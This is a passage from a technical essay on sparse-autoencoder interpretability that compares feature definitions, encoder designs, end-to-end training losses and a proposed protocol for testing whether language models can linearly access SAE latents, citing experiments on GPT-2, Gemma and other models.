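In deeper networks, a feature in an early layer has no fixed effect on the output, because its effect passes through many later components and depends on what else is in the text. A definition by effects alone would also merge features that have the same effect but different causes. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses a stricter definition, in which a feature is a linear direction with a specific function in the model. It describes the hypothesis built on this definition, that such features can usefully explain any mechanism,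 as very open to counterevidence. For example, if one part of a network read "red" and "square" separately while another read "red square" as a unit, no single set of directions would be right for both.

### Features as the most compact description

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the approach that the Apollo researchers criticise. They define a layer's features by the most economical sparse dictionary that describes its activation vectors, and require only that some function can recover the strengths. It need not be linear. The directions, each of length 1, must satisfy

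‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2k nonzero entries, where k is the largest number of features active together. This ensures that two different codes never produce the same vector. The plane with three features doesn't meet the condition when k = 2, because the directions add up to zero, so v = (1, 1, 1) gives Av = 0. (Its codes are unique only because strengths can't be negative.) The onion code also fails, since its directions are parallel.

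Peng and colleagues prove that if such a dictionary exists and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, it is essentially the only efficient one. Any dictionary that describes the inputs exactly needs at least k features for some of them, and one with fewer directions needs at least 2k for some. They compare this to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree", but would then need an extra word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree alone.

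This result fits with the coloured shapes because the theorem requires varied combinations. If red and square always appear at the same strengths, one direction for "red square" describes them perfectly, and the theorem doesn't apply. If their strengths vary independently, a single direction can't describe a vivid red object that is only vaguely square, so the shorter description fails. Compactness can therefore recover separate colours and shapes from some data, but whether it does depends on the data, not on what later layers read.

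The theory also predicts that SAEs too small to contain every feature will learn the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will learn these too. The researchers tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts and counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. The median share for principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variance, was 1 per cent.

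The theory also makes a prediction about broad features that seem to disappear in larger SAEs. On one model, the best latent for "begins with the letter a" got worse as the SAE grew, then improved at the largest sizes. According to the theory, medium-sized SAEs have too few latents, so they merge the general feature with its subtypes. The effect disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so part of what looks like instability may come from setting L0 too low.

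These results are good evidence that the vectors have stable, compact structure that an SAE can find. They can't show whether a network uses that structure, because an embedding model's vector is its final output and has no later layers. Search systems usually compare such vectors by inner products, so the overall score depends on all the features. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions on residual streams. Even if features matched across SAEs there, that would only show that the activations have a stable structure, and someone would still have to check whether later layers read along the same directions.

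### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Experiments could settle several of these disputes. They could test whether networks rely on features that no linear probe can read accurately at the layer in question, and whether different components read a vector along the same directions. They could also test whether the most compact dictionary matches the features that simplify the causal graph. If it does, much of the argument between Peng and colleagues and the Apollo researchers would lose its practical importance.

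Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In the comments on the Apollo post, one reader argued that it isn't a problem if an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red". A researcher can add up the effects of the two latents to get the effect of "red", and can still tell from the latents which concepts the model represents. Someone replied that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, since they represent the activations without any error and every direction is a combination of them. In their view, a decomposition should find the combinations that the model uses. The two agreed on the facts about the coloured shapes, but the reader wanted a translation into human concepts and the person replying wanted the parts of a mechanism.

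Whether the inert gender neuron matters also depends on a person's purpose. A company that shares a model's activations with outsiders should care that anyone can read a person's gender from them, even if the model doesn't, but someone trying to predict the model's answers should ignore the neuron. A researcher studying what one layer passes to the next may want the 0.4 that went into the vector in the plane, while a researcher explaining the model's behaviour also needs the zero that its neurons received.

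When the purpose is to explain behaviour, what counts as a feature should depend on the later layers' trained weights. If "can access" means only that some layer of the same type could read the feature, the definition is too loose because it includes the gender neuron. But requiring one inner product to read the feature accurately would wrongly exclude features that the network uses with distortion or decodes over several layers. Linear readings still matter, because a feature can influence the next component only through normalisation or by changing at least one of that component's inner products with x. That inner product doesn't have to measure the feature's strength accurately, and with interference it often won't.

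## How should an encoder be designed and tested if access matters?

An SAE's encoder limits how far a latent's value can differ from anything the later layers could compute, and the training loss determines which information gets a latent. Researchers can change the encoder and the loss independently.

### Better thresholds on a single reading

The strictest designs keep one inner product per latent and change only the threshold after it. Their main aim is to correct a bias called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent, with a direction of length 1, accounts for the whole activation vector at strength s. With the usual sparsity penalty, training minimises

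(s − z)² + λz,

which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. The penalty therefore makes every active latent too weak by the same amount. A negative bias does similar damage. If interference produces false readings of up to 0.2, a ReLU with a bias of −0.2 removes them but also turns a correct reading of 1 into 0.8. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 removes the same false readings and leaves the 1 unchanged.

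Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength:

z = 1[w·x + β > 0] × ReLU(w′·x + β′).

The first factor is a gate that equals 1 or 0. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate's reading, so it no longer lowers the strengths. The gate and the strength share one linear reading per latent, because the researchers made w′ a positive multiple of w, say cw. They showed that the encoder is then equivalent to a JumpReLU with a threshold of β′ − cβ. When they let the two vectors vary independently, each latent had a second independent reading and the SAE had 50% more parameters, but the results were slightly worse.

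On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs often needed only half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well, even though the ReLU SAEs had dictionaries 50 per cent larger. Correcting the activation strengths of a frozen ReLU SAE, without changing its directions, achieved only a small part of this improvement, so most of it came from better directions. If a deep encoder beats only a ReLU SAE, a better threshold might have achieved the same improvement.

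*AbsTopK* (2025) derives encoders of this kind from an iterative solver, which makes clear what they have in common. Each step of the solver adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, giving a vector u, and then finds the z that minimises

½‖z − u‖² + μR(z),

where μ is the step size and R is a sparsity penalty. If the solver starts from an empty code, u is just μDᵀx, one inner product for each latent. With strengths restricted to positive values and R(z) = λΣzᵢ, the answer is ReLU(u − μλ). If R instead charges λ for each active latent regardless of its strength, the answer keeps every entry above √(2μλ) unchanged and sets the rest to zero, as a JumpReLU does. If R forbids more than k active latents, the answer is TopK.

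An SAE replaces μDᵀ with trainable weights and stops after this one step. The thresholds correspond to different penalties. But none of these encoders corrects its readings for the other features it has detected, so they all miss a weak feature 1 in the plane.

### A strong encoder for training only

An SAE's dictionary and its final encoder can come from different training runs. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), an early paper on the TopK encoder, says that sparse feature learning typically uses one algorithm to learn a dictionary and another to encode new inputs with it. Researchers could train the dictionary with an iterative encoder or a solver such as FISTA, which may distort the dictionary less than a standard encoder would. They could then freeze the dictionary and train a standard encoder to match the resulting codes as closely as possible.

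In the plane, the finished SAE would still return zero for feature 1 when its true strength is 0.4, but its directions would be right. Fitting the standard encoder would also measure how linearly accessible each latent is, because the remaining error is how much of the latent's strength a single reading misses.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the dictionaries SAEs had learned and replacing the encoders with gradient pursuit, a fast relative of matching pursuit. Gradient pursuit did better than the encoders, though by much less for Gated SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. Dictionaries from ReLU SAEs with about 100 active latents also worked better than those from SAEs with about 10, even when gradient pursuit could use only 10. The best sparsity for learning a dictionary may therefore differ from the sparsity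 a researcher wants in the finished code, which is another reason to train the dictionary and encoder separately.

They did not test whether the language model could access what the solver recovered. They describe Bricken and colleagues' argument about this and say that whether it is true is "an important question for future work".

### Encoders limited by the remaining layers

A less strict design allows the encoder as many nonlinear steps as there are layers left in the network. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* points out that each step of an iterative encoder is limited by linear accessibility, because it takes inner products with the current remainder. One step therefore resembles one MLP layer.

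In Vompa's experiment on CLIP, four steps of IHT-SAE gave nearly all of the improvement. That is within this limit, since about six of the image encoder's twelve layers remained after the one he studied. The SAE had 3,072 latents, the same as the number of neurons in each of the model's MLP layers, so each step was also about as wide as one of those layers. On Qwen3-4B, however, the encoder that best preserved the model's predictions exceeded the limit. It was MP-SAE with 32 steps, and only about 17 of the model's 36 layers remained.

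The encoder's width needs a limit too. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an encoder with one hidden layer could have 3,072 hidden units, to match the next MLP layer, instead of the 8,448 that O'Neill and colleagues used. This follows Pimentel and colleagues' principle that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the activations. Matching the width still gives only an upper limit on what the later layers compute. Nobody appears to have published an SAE whose depth and width follow this rule.

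Unrestricted encoders run until the code stops improving. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, BeFOND, which infers the code through repeated interaction between latents instead of using a trained encoder. A latent that explains part of the input reduces the evidence for others that overlap with it. On artificial data, BeFOND recovered dictionaries and detected rare features better than SAEs with trained encoders, and its advantage grew as superposition increased. These results make it a good candidate for learning a dictionary, to which researchers could then fit a standard encoder, but they don't show that a network could compute the same codes.

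### Bringing the later layers into training

Limiting the encoder does nothing about the inert gender neuron, since one inner product reads it perfectly. To leave it out, the training loss has to depend on what the later layers do. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a comparison of outputs. They passed the SAE's reconstruction through the frozen later layers and minimised

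KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where y is the model's original output distribution, ŷ is its output from the reconstruction, and KL measures how much the two differ. With this loss, an SAE gains nothing by spending a latent on information that doesn't affect the output.

A second version adds the squared error between the original and new activations at every later layer. Without this term, the reconstruction might produce the right output through computations that the model doesn't normally use. All the SAEs were at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with standard ReLU encoders and 46,080 latents. The table gives results for several sparsity penalties.

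| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Added loss on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Reconstruction, higher penalty | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, lower penalty | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For about the same effect on the model's predictions, the end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the SAE trained on reconstruction. Changing the loss achieved this without adding a hidden layer. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the reconstruction SAE more data or a larger dictionary didn't close the gap. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Adam Karvonen that briefly fine-tuning on both outputs and reconstruction gains much of the benefit with less compute.

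The purely end-to-end SAE had two serious faults. Its reconstructions led to very different activations at later layers, although the final outputs were similar, and retraining it from another random start produced quite different features. Apparently, many sets of directions can lead the model to the same output. Adding the terms for later layers made the features much more reproducible and kept the activations close to normal, while L0 remained low. Braun and colleagues also found a direction with little effect on the model that the reconstruction SAE preserved and the SAE with these added terms did not. We would want an SAE to drop a feature like the gender neuron in the same way.

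An end-to-end loss could make a deep encoder less trustworthy, though. An encoder with enough layers could compute part of the model's answer itself and write it along a direction that the later layers pass straight to the output. The loss would then be low because the encoder had replaced some of the model's computation. Matching the later activations guards against this, since a layer that received a finished answer too early would probably have unusual activations.

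Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss and changed how a TopK encoder chooses its latents. They were responding to a weakness of squared error: in GPT-2, the effect of a disturbance of a given length could vary by three orders of magnitude with its direction. Let g be the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to x. Their gradient-aware SAE keeps the k latents with the largest values of

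zⱼ(1 + β|dⱼ·g|).

The second term estimates how much removing latent j would change the loss. They set β to 100,000. Since typical values of |dⱼ·g| were around 0.000025, this setting multiplied an average latent's score by about 3.5. The selected latents keep their original strengths zⱼ, which are linear readings.

At layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, gradient-aware SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and disturbed the model's predictions slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34 per cent of their latents were dead, compared with 43 per cent for TopK. The improvement was much larger in steering, where adding a latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of its associated tokens by more than five times as much on average, with smaller increases for other tokens. The strongest latents were about equally effective in both kinds of SAE, but the gradient-aware SAE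 had fewer latents that had no effect.

However, its encoder needs more than the activation vector. Computing g requires a forward and backward pass through the later layers, and the prediction loss depends on the actual next token. The choice of latents can therefore reflect information that isn't available at that layer. Olmo and colleagues also warn that gradients may be misleading if the model's output has plateaus around typical activations.

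Deshpande's Decoder-Preserving SAE instead protects linear readouts, meaning linear probes fitted to the activations. Let the rows of X be a batch of n activation vectors and X̂ their reconstructions. For any list y of target values, the best linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights makes the predictions K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The loss adds a term for the difference between these predictions and those of a new probe fitted to the reconstructions:

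α‖X − X̂‖²/‖X‖² + γ‖K_X Y − K_X̂ Y‖²/‖K_X Y‖².

Y contains randomly drawn targets, so the method needs no labels. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, and the two SAEs in each pair differed only in the extra term. The term reduced the difference between readouts by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent on new data without increasing reconstruction error. About two thirds of random targets clearly benefited, and about 9 per cent did clearly worse.

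Deshpande cautions that preserving readouts doesn't show that the frozen network will respond in the same way, because its weights don't adapt to the reconstruction as a new probe's do. If every activation vector is rotated by the same angle, K_X doesn't change, because a refitted probe's weights can rotate to match. But a frozen neuron with weights (1, 0) and input (1, 0) would output 1 before a 90-degree rotation and 0 after it. The reconstruction term has to stay in the loss to rule out such rotations.

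The experiments support this caution. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the new SAEs' reconstructions changed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than the paired SAEs' reconstructions did. But the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at completing sentences with the right person's name. On Pythia-160M, the extra term also did not improve probes restricted to five latents. Giving a new probe better access on average is different from preserving the model's behavior, and neither guarantees latents that match known concepts.

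### A test for deep encoders

Researchers could check a deep encoder after training, whatever its design. The protocol below combines tests mostly used on other methods.

1. For each latent, fit one linear reading with a threshold to predict its strength, and record how much of the variation it explains on new inputs.
2. Remove the latent's contribution zⱼdⱼ from the activation vector, leave everything else in place, and measure the change in the model's output.
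3. Compare the effects of latents that the linear reading predicts well with the effects of those it predicts poorly.
4. Repeat all of this on a network with the same architecture and random weights.

The first step needs a lot of data because latents are rarely active. In the MLP encoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained, an average live latent was active on about 0.24 per cent of tokens. A sample of 150,000 tokens would contain only about 350 active examples, fewer than the 768 weights in the linear reading. Collecting ten active examples per weight would take over 3 million tokens. A TopK SAE would be a useful comparison. Its latents are linear readings, but whether one is active also depends on the values of the others, so the effective threshold varies between inputs and even these latents wouldn't score perfectly.

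For the second step, the comparison must use changes of similar size, since removing a strong latent has a larger effect. Random directions are too easy a baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes earlier work in which SAE errors seemed unusually harmful compared with random disturbances of the same length. The difference disappeared when researchers instead used the direction between two real activation vectors. That baseline would also suit ablations.

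The two measurements together give four possible results for a latent.

| | Removing it has a clear effect | Removing it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| One reading predicts it well | A standard encoder would probably have been enough | The information is easy to read but the model doesn't use it, like the gender neuron |
| One reading predicts it poorly | The model may use something that a single reading misses | The encoder recovers or computes something that the model doesn't use |

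If nearly all latents were in the top row, the objection to the deep encoder would be much weaker, but so would the case for using one. Many latents at the bottom right would support Bricken and colleagues' worry. A large group at the bottom left would be the most important result, because it would suggest that a standard encoder misses features that matter.

That group would need a further check, because a clear effect doesn't prove that the model treats the latent as a unit. Removing a latent for "a and b" removes part of both features, which changes the output even if the model reads them separately. Researchers could also compare inputs that have the same linear reading but different deep encoder values. In the plane, the reading along d₁ is −0.1 when the three features have strengths (0.4, 1, 0) and also when they have strengths (0, 0.2, 0). If behaviour that depends on feature 1 differed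 between such inputs, the later layers must have recovered more than that reading contains.

Comparing with a network that has random weights helps to separate what the trained network learned from what the encoder and the text contribute. If a deep encoder produced just as many poorly predicted latents on the random network, they would be little evidence about training. It would be good evidence that the trained network had learned to use features without linear access if poorly predicted latents with clear effects were common only there. Random networks still have some structure, though, because random layers can make some combinations of features linearly readable.

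*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this control and found that the usual automated scores fail to separate SAEs fitted to trained transformers from SAEs fitted to random ones. This weakens a common argument for SAEs, because a high score, such as the MLP encoder's on GPT-2, can't by itself show that an SAE has found features the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later studied whether SAEs beat random baselines.

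The full protocol is only a proposal for deep encoders. Researchers have replaced all of a model's activations with iterative encoders' reconstructions and measured how its predictions change, which tests the latents together. They have also tried nonlinear probes and alignment maps on random networks. But no published study appears to have fitted linear readings to a deep encoder's latents, compared the effects of removing well-predicted and poorly predicted latents, or repeated that comparison with random weights.

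### The error that no linear map predicts

Engels and colleagues applied a similar linear test to the "dark matter" that standard SAEs leave out, fitting the best linear map from the activation vector x to the SAE's error, x − x̂. They used SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Costa and colleagues have linked this dark matter to features without linear access.

The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A missing feature could produce this result. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction d, and its strength equals w·x, the error contains d(w·x), which is a linear function of x. A standard encoder with another latent could recover such a feature, so a deeper encoder isn't necessary.

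In the middle layers, larger SAEs with the same L0 had less error overall, but the part of the error that no linear map predicted stayed about the same. New SAEs trained on this part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linearly predictable part. It still increased the models' prediction loss, roughly in proportion to its size.

This remainder could include features without linear access, but it could also come from noise or the encoder's mistakes. For example, when a ReLU sets the reading for feature 1 to zero, the missing strength isn't a linear function of x. To see how much the encoder contributed, Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit and kept the dictionary. The nonlinear error fell only slightly. It fell more when they used the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers to predict it.

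A better encoder on the same dictionary would therefore remove little of this error, though training a new dictionary with an iterative encoder might remove more.

### Matching the encoder to its purpose

Researchers tracing circuits need a standard encoder because they can split its readings into contributions from each earlier layer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that iterative codes are less suitable for this analysis. The loss should include the later layers, because a circuit is meant to explain how the model reaches its output.

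Steering adds a direction from the dictionary to the activations and doesn't use the encoder, so researchers can train with as strong an encoder as they like. They should choose directions by their effects, including unwanted effects.

A monitor for a deployed model may need to detect a feature that is hidden by interference. A few correction steps may be worthwhile if they find it more reliably, even if the model itself can't read it, but each step adds to the compute the monitor needs. The gradient-aware encoder is unsuitable for live monitoring because it needs to know the next token. A linear probe should be the baseline, since classifiers on Gemma's raw activations did almost as well as those on the best sparse codes.

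Someone who wants to know what information the activations contain, whether or not the model uses it, should choose the strongest encoder that still works on inputs unlike its training data.

| Purpose | Encoder | Training loss | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing circuits | Standard, with a Gated, JumpReLU or TopK threshold | End-to-end with later layers | Remove latents and test the circuit's predictions |
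| Steering | Any encoder during training, none afterwards | Reconstruction, with gradient-aware selection if affordable | Measure intended and unwanted changes in the output |
| Monitoring | Standard, with a few correction steps if they help | Reconstruction | Compare with a linear probe on labelled examples, including unfamiliar combinations |
| Finding what information is present | Unrestricted | Reconstruction | Test on new combinations and on a network with random weights |
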